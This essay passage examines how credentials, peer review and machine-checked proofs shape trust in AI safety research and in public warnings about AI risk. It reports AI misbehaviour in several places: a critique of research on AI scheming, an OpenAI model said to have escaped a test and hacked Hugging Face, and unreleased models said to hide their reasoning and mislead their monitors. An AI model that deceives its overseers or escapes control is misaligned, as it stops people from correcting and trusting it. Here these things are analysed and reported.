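Authors without an institution can post on LessWrong, but they must gain the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum. Transformer describes discussion on both sites as detailed, quick and in good faith to a degree rarely seen in traditional venues. But commenters choose what to read, and the founders of the Alignment Journal call the feedback on forums and preprints "extremely uneven", saying that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They have an interest in saying so, since they are offering an alternative.

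Because posts get uneven attention, a lack of critical comments is hard to interpret. Several experts may have read the post and found no fault, or nobody may have read past the introduction. Holden Karnofsky misread AI researchers' silence about MIRI in much the same way. Conference review is inconsistent, but it at least makes someone responsible for reading the paper.

In their study of the community, Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the forums' readers also tend to start from the same assumptions. A commenter who already expects AI to deceive its developers will readily find mistakes in a method for detecting deception, but is less likely to ask whether the model deceived anyone. That question was disputed in 2025.

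### Scheming models and signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes sign language, which peaked in the 1970s. Psychologists had taught chimpanzees more than a hundred signs each. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", observers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may only have been pointing out water and a bird. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was often copying signs the teacher had just made.

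Summerfield and his colleagues thought that research on scheming had similar weaknesses:

- It relied too much on striking anecdotes.
- Many studies started without a clear hypothesis and lacked a control condition, a comparison case without the supposed cause.
- Researchers had no strong theory of what scheming is.
- They described models' behaviour in words that imply beliefs and desires, without showing that the models had any.

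Control conditions matter in experiments on scheming. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give a model a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, and it withholds information from them in 12 of 100 runs. If it also withholds information in 11 of 100 runs without that goal, the goal explains almost none of the behavior, and the model may just be leaving things out. If it never withholds information without the goal, the case for scheming is much stronger.

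The complaint about anecdotes is only partly right, because safety testers often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, and one well-documented case is enough to show that it can. But one case doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it, so it can't support a claim that models tend to scheme. Defenders can also say that "the model lied" is convenient shorthand. That is reasonable among specialists who know what the experiment involved, but journalists and ministers who read the phrase usually don't know that.

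The comparison with ape language research favours academic credentials less clearly than it might seem to. The ape researchers were university psychologists, and the leading journal *Science* published the first results on Washoe. The correction came ten years later, when another psychologist who had set out to show that an ape could learn language went back over the recordings. Summerfield and his colleagues released their criticism as a preprint, so safety researchers could read it without waiting for peer review. In both cases, it helped to have a critic with relevant expertise who was willing to doubt the main claim.

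### Separate groups within the peer-reviewed literature

Publishing at conferences doesn't necessarily bring researchers such critics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from a total of 102,329. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed based on its keywords, and labelled authors based on their papers.

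Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, either safety or ethics. Pairs of safety and ethics authors were also further apart in the network than when they shuffled the labels at random, with 16.9% within five coauthorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Roytburg and Miller's finding about the people who connect the two groups is weaker. The 1% of authors with the most coauthors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the effect comes from the importance of very prolific authors in any such network. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, so the two groups are separate, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

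All the papers in this sample were in conference proceedings, so forums can't explain the split. Conferences may help to preserve it, because OpenReview matches papers to reviewers partly by comparing each paper with the reviewers' own publications. A safety paper will therefore tend to go to safety specialists. The split could be greater among preprints and forum posts, which the study left out.

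Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They took the ethics papers from two established conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they gathered the safety papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 organisations and various individuals. They found that ethics and safety researchers both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so each group could supply competent reviewers for some of the other's work.

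### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is meant to give alignment research its own venue with outside reviewers. Its founders think that conferences favour short-term gains in what AI can do and that traditional journals are slow, expensive and unfamiliar with the subject. Managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run operations, and a senior board of eight makes the scholarly decisions.

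The Alignment Journal's board includes people from inside and outside universities, according to its announcement of its editors. Dylan Hadfield-Menell teaches at MIT and Andrew Saxe at University College London. Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate of MIRI, works outside a university on mathematical theories of safe agents. Daniel Murfet left a permanent post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne to lead research at Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. The advisory board includes Paul Christiano, who helped review MIRI's papers in 2016, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

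A senior editor usually recruits another researcher to manage each paper. The journal lists papers under review on its website so that anyone can volunteer as a reviewer, and editors assess volunteers by their research expertise. A capable person without a degree can therefore offer to review without knowing the editor.

The journal pays its reviewers. Under the starting formula its founders proposed, a reviewer earns a basic fee of $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before the four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives after three weeks therefore earns $600. An excellent review doubles the basic fee, in this case from $500 to $1,000, and writing the published summary adds $300. A reviewer who does both within two weeks earns $1,500.

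The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that they say a typical American research paper costs to produce. They warn that editors might pay their friends generously, and that outsiders might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. They add that some of the best-qualified people, such as staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, may not be allowed to accept payment, though they could ask the journal to give it to charity.

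Each accepted paper appears with a summary by one of its reviewers, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract. The reviewer has to explain the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and say who would benefit from reading it. Authors can ask for changes, and if they can't agree with the reviewers and editors, they may withdraw the paper. The founders tried this at a 2025 conference and saw little conflict between authors and reviewers.

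One summary from that trial covered a paper in a tradition of decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) that goes back to Yudkowsky. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained that the paper defined a "fair" decision problem and gave conditions under which an agent would not want to rewrite its own decision procedure. He warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", but he recommended a careful reading to anyone interested in evaluating decision theories. This is much more useful to a funder than a bare acceptance because it separates the difficulty of the proofs from the value of the ideas. Reviewers of MIRI's papers in 2016 had struggled with the same distinction.

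To be accepted by the journal, a paper must make correct claims and state any serious caveats prominently, add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". Its main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Editors will reject without review most benchmark papers, position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and tests of dangerous abilities that don't advance theory.

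Much of what safety organisations produce, and many forum posts, would therefore not qualify. The journal is mainly for theoretical work, which conferences serve worst. It also requires a preprint under the authors' own names, so reviewers can easily find out who wrote a paper, and an author without credentials has less protection than at NeurIPS.

The journal is not independent of the field. Most of its money comes from two philanthropic funds that support AI safety, and its parent organisation also runs the PIBBSS fellowship. Whether it provides outside scrutiny will depend on how many reviewers it attracts from neighbouring subjects.

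MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that the journal was open to all authors. At that point its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed. By early December the journal had been open for only about six weeks, so employers and funders can't yet learn much from an acceptance there.

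### Proofs that a computer can check

A reader who can't judge an author can still trust a result that a machine has checked. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it. Mathematicians have to write the theorem and its proof as code. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thinks mathematicians most value being able to work with people they have never met. They don't need to know a collaborator's record if the proof passes Lean's check.

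In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, so readers had no human author whose degree or reputation they could look up. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. It had warned that results without a formal proof could contain problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

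Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the theorem in the code, but a person must still check that this is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. A careless programmer might write the theorem for all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement but reject any attempt to prove it.

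Incomplete coverage is more common than a wrong statement. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, but the words "checked in Lean" alone could easily mislead a reader.

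Checking the statement can also take expertise. Axiom Math's computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which a reader has to understand to confirm that it is the right theorem. Understanding them is still much less work than reading a proof of about 15,000 pages.

### How much safety research a machine could check

Theoretical alignment research could use the same method. One paper under review at the Alignment Journal studies when people can safely let a panel of AI reviewers approve another AI's actions, even though none of the reviewers fully shares the people's goals. In the simplest case, the people's interests are an average of two reviewers' interests. Any action that benefits both reviewers then benefits the people too, so requiring both to approve is safe. The paper extends this result to larger panels that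 can tolerate some disapproval.

Lean could check this reasoning completely, but researchers would need experiments to find out whether any real AI models have interests that combine in the required way, or whether they would vote honestly. A formal proof would also have helped with one of MIRI's papers in 2016, where a reviewer found gaps in the main theorem's proof, but it wouldn't have settled the more important doubt about whether the theorem mattered.

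Most safety research now consists of experiments, which can be checked by replication. Results showing that something fails can be easy to verify. If a researcher publishes a prompt that makes a public model ignore its safeguards, anyone with access to the model can try it without relying on the researcher's credentials. Claims that a method works are much harder to check, because a method that succeeds in every trial may still fail in a situation nobody tried. Developers rely on these claims when they release a model, and the claims often concern systems that outsiders can't test.

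Arguments about future systems are the hardest to check. No program can confirm that an AI much more capable than people would resist correction, and no one can yet test this by experiment. Readers of such arguments still have to rely on careful critics or the author's reputation.

### AI-written papers and unknown authors

Fluent writing used to be weak evidence that an author had put in some effort. Language models now produce it easily, so editors get many more papers that look competent. This makes good papers by newcomers harder to find. For example, if a journal receives 100 papers from unknown authors, 20 of them good, and its editor has time to read 50 chosen at random, the editor will find about ten good ones. If the journal also receives 300 worthless AI-written papers, the editor will find only two or three.

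An editor in this position has a strong reason to read only papers by authors with familiar names or institutions, which would exclude all 20 good papers. ArXiv's endorsement rule works similarly. Credentials can therefore become more valuable when text is easy to produce, even though AI has made it easier to do good work without them.

Automated screening is an alternative that doesn't depend on the author's identity. If a screen in the same example lets through 90% of the good papers and 20% of the others, 18 good papers and 76 others will remain. An editor who reads 50 of these will find nearly ten good ones, almost as many as before.

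The publisher Frontiers already filters out roughly 35% of submissions before an editor sees them, partly with automated checks. The Alignment Journal's founders allow authors to use AI, but say that text easily recognisable as mostly AI-written still tends to be poor. They plan to show editors AI-text detector results as a reason to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

Another tool, QED, scores biology preprints without using the author's name, institution or country. Its developers scored 57,455 preprints, and The Scientist reports that in a smaller test, papers with higher scores tended to be published in higher-ranked journals. Some low-scoring papers reached prominent journals, and some high-scoring papers did not. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist who was not involved, thought the score could be a useful indication of quality but shouldn't decide anyone's career.

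A screen of this kind would help an unknown author with a sound experiment more than one with an original argument about future AI, because AI reviewers at AAAI were weakest at judging novelty and importance. A newcomer with a machine-checked theorem or a demonstration that others can run needs only a few minutes of a reader's time, while one with an argument still has to persuade a qualified person to spend an afternoon on it.

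## Whose warnings about AI risk are believed

Voters and most ministers can't check arguments about future AI, so they judge a warning largely by who gives it. The people who first warned that AI could end humanity persuaded few of them. Since 2023, famous professors and then employees of AI companies have given much the same warning to a much larger audience.

### Famous scientists and the 2023 statement

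Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began to give similar warnings that year, and in July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

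In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center listed the signatories with their titles and institutions, and separated AI scientists from other notable figures. Hinton and Bengio came first, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the statement contained no argument, its force came from the people who signed it.

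Karnofsky had asked for endorsements like these in 2011, when MIRI couldn't supply them. But the signatories committed to much less than MIRI believed. Someone could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely, or while rejecting MIRI's reasons for expecting it.

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, among them Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, made a fuller case in the journal *Science*. By then Bengio was chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings, which governments had commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. Its senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton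 computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The report recommends no policies and describes where experts disagree.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience. They argue that AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than humans at everything, and that everyone will die if they succeed. Reviewers had to decide how to treat such a large claim from a book whose better-known author, Yudkowsky, has no degree.

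One of the harshest reviews, Watkins's (2025) *The guru of the AI apocalypse* in the New Statesman, recounts that burnout at the age of 11 left Yudkowsky unable to continue in mainstream education, and says he is "not a serious person". Most of the review would read the same if Yudkowsky had a doctorate, because Watkins makes more of his Harry Potter fan fiction, of admirers such as Peter Thiel, and of the death of Yudkowsky's younger brother in 2004, which Watkins thinks explains his preoccupation with extinction. Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, and Watkins admits to having no idea whether AI will one day kill everyone.

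James Ball's response in the Spectator, *The end is nigh* (2025), first gives reasons for hearing Yudkowsky out. Yudkowsky was among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously, he helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start it. Ball accepts the argument's account of how current models work and how quickly AI has improved. But he thinks the argument leaves out an essential step, because it doesn't explain why safeguards would inevitably fail or why a much more advanced AI would necessarily kill people.

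Ball also objects to their remedy, in which nuclear powers would threaten military strikes on any country that pursued the research. He thinks this could easily start a nuclear war. He says the authors often admit that they are outside their expertise and make confident recommendations anyway. This is a fair complaint, but a doctorate in computer science wouldn't have answered it, because it concerns their knowledge of international relations.

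Several other reviewers concentrated on the argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opens by saying that the only question that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says she isn't the most qualified person to judge it, then complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that aren't fully explained. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the case as open. One effective altruist, who had hoped the field's founder would explain clearly why experts are worried, found the book vague and abstract.

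Journalists can also imply credentials that an author lacks. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* introduced Yudkowsky as a "philosopher and computer scientist". Both descriptions are defensible, but newspaper readers will probably assume he has a degree or a university post.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a similar message and was received more warmly, though Bostrom had other advantages besides his post at Oxford. Yudkowsky and Soares chose their tone deliberately. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who favour gradual measures think moderation keeps them on good terms with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a blunt case. Each side may be right about its own audience, and bluntness hurts MIRI most among academics, many of whom already distrusted MIRI.

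### Tests of the messenger

Scientists start with an advantage. In the October 2024 Pew survey, 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The figure was 88% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans, counting people who lean towards each party, so a professor's title helps more with Democrats. But Pew asked about scientists in general, and someone who trusts them may still doubt one who predicts the end of humanity, especially if another scientist on the same programme disagrees.

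In a small experiment reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers to read one of four passages, assigned at random. The first was by Russell, the textbook author. The second, by the technologist Bill Joy, was mostly about other dangerous technologies. The third was a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Readers responded most favourably to Russell's passage, but none of the passages changed their opinions about AI risk much.

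Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The passages differed in content as well as authorship. To measure the effect of the name alone, a researcher would have to give every reader the same passage but vary whether it was attributed to a professor, a company employee or an unknown writer. Ordinary voters might also respond differently from specialists who already have opinions about AI.

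### Whether machine learning expertise covers AI risk

LeCun won the same award as Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, but he thinks the danger is negligible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, or p(doom). LeCun says 0%, Hinton and Paul Christiano say about 50%, and Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy say nearly 100%. The numbers come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Voters can't settle the question by trusting the most eminent researchers, because those researchers disagree. Credentials don't separate the pessimists from the rest either, since Yudkowsky, who has no degree, agrees with Yampolskiy, a professor.

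One explanation is that a researcher can be excellent at machine learning and know little about the arguments for extinction risk. Field looked for evidence of this in the same survey by asking how well people knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. The table gives the percentage who knew at least a little about each idea. The rest had never heard of it or knew only the name.

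| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 100% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 57% | 74% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |

Scalable oversight refers to ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Field says in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure covers only those who knew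 it well or fairly well. The 37% in the table also includes people who knew only a little.

People who knew AI safety ideas such as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence were usually more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But only about 25 people knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

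The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read safety research, and people who find its premises silly soon stop. If people doubted the warnings mainly because they didn't know the research, the reading experiment should have changed more minds, though a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

A more basic objection is that Field chose which ideas count as knowledge of AI risk. He took the safety terms from reviews of the safety literature and his definition of advanced AI from a member of MIRI's staff. He ran the survey during the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same programme. The questions therefore partly measure who has read one community's work. A researcher on algorithmic discrimination could choose four terms from their own literature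 and might well find that safety researchers didn't know them.

Respondents can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. About four in ten barely knew two of the machine learning terms, but nobody would conclude from this that they weren't experts in machine learning.

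The objection doesn't remove the gap, because the alignment problem isn't obscure and a third of respondents had at most heard of it. A PhD in machine learning prepares someone to judge what current systems can do and whether an experiment is sound, but it doesn't require studying how a system more capable than people would behave. The safety researchers in the survey, however, knew somewhat less about standard machine learning than other respondents. According to Transformer, Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that its users are very confident but know very little.

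Of the survey's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, but a campaigner on either side could quote only the figure that suits them. The averages for each profession are based on very few people. Those for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 respondents. The industry group was the most inclined to call the risks overstated. By contrast, about 40% of respondents to an earlier and much larger survey that Field cites saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

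### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies can have authority without any academic standing, because they see models that outsiders can't. They used to exercise it mostly in private. In 2024, the company Gladstone AI wrote a report on the dangers of advanced AI for the US State Department after speaking with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, Gladstone passed on employees' concerns without naming them or their employers. Many expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

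By 2026, more AI company insiders were speaking openly. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that some experts had left their companies in protest and others had gone public. In July, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

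The warnings reached a much larger audience in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that this was correct. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The BBC reported that his post had more than 10 million views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

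Hubinger used to work at MIRI and belonged to the same intellectual community as Yudkowsky long before he had access to Anthropic's models. His job at Anthropic made people listen to him as they had rarely listened to MIRI. It also helped that in July an OpenAI model had escaped a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which gave readers a recent example of an AI that its developers failed to control.

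His estimate lost details as it spread. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes it to several researchers and says "this decade", which shortens his ten years to about four. By November, CBS News was reporting it as a 10% chance, although he had said more than 10%. He had also said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence. People who rely on an expert's standing get the number without the reasoning, and cannot tell when the number has changed.

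On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. The groups don't need independent experts to show that the companies knew of the danger, because they can quote the companies' leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cite Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance AI development could end in disaster. According to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they also quote Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. The remarks are better evidence of what the companies believed than of how likely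 a catastrophe is.

Company leaders' public statements are also evidence in a suit with the opposite aim. In September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed the same day. According to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*, four paying users of AI services have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs say that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that the companies could ask Congress for safety rules or an exemption from competition law.

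Anonymous employees also made news in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the companies' internal debates. The sources said unreleased models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when this cost it money.

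Politicians responded at once. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nobody in Congress could yet have known the employees' names or degrees, and the reason to listen to them was their access to the models.

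### What an insider's warning is worth

One reason to doubt AI companies' warnings is that the companies may profit from frightening people. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares. Investors may pay more for a product that seems powerful enough to end the world. Fear can also lead to regulation that small competitors can't afford. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who make this complaint about the companies' calls for scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Transformer describes a related tactic, in which companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who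 must build the technology first.

This explains an executive's warning much better than Coxon's. Coxon had just given up his job. He accused both his former employers of gambling with people's lives, and said that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press. Employees who leak to journalists also risk their careers, and those who own shares would lose money if their warnings slowed the company down. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that even Anthropic's share prospectus listed existential risks to humanity, but that is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

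People who play down the risk have interests too. Jensen Huang, who calls the fears a distraction, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI developers use to train their models. Discounting everyone with a financial stake would leave the public with academics, nonprofits and former employees, few of whom have seen the newest systems.

Sincerity doesn't make a forecast accurate. Many people join a company's safety team because they already believe that AI is extremely dangerous, so their agreement partly reflects who applied. Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable models, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This could be because they know more, but it could also be because colleagues who weren't worried left, or because people who work together every day influence each other.

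Insiders deserve more trust about what an unreleased model did in a test than about the chance of extinction within ten years. They are the best available witnesses to the tests. They have much less of an advantage in estimating the chance of extinction, which depends on systems that nobody has built and on how governments and rival companies respond. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, think it reckless to ignore people who have seen models the public hasn't, but concede that the insiders' warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of the forecasts, but a company could confirm or refute accounts of its tests by publishing its records.

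Governments can check some of these accounts if the companies let them. According to CBS News, in September Britain's AI Security Institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic had not shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with any security body outside the United States. Amodei's plan for slowing down included independent evaluators with access to companies' safety practices, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators access like an employee's. These evaluators could tell ministers what the models do, but ministers would still have to decide whose forecasts to believe.
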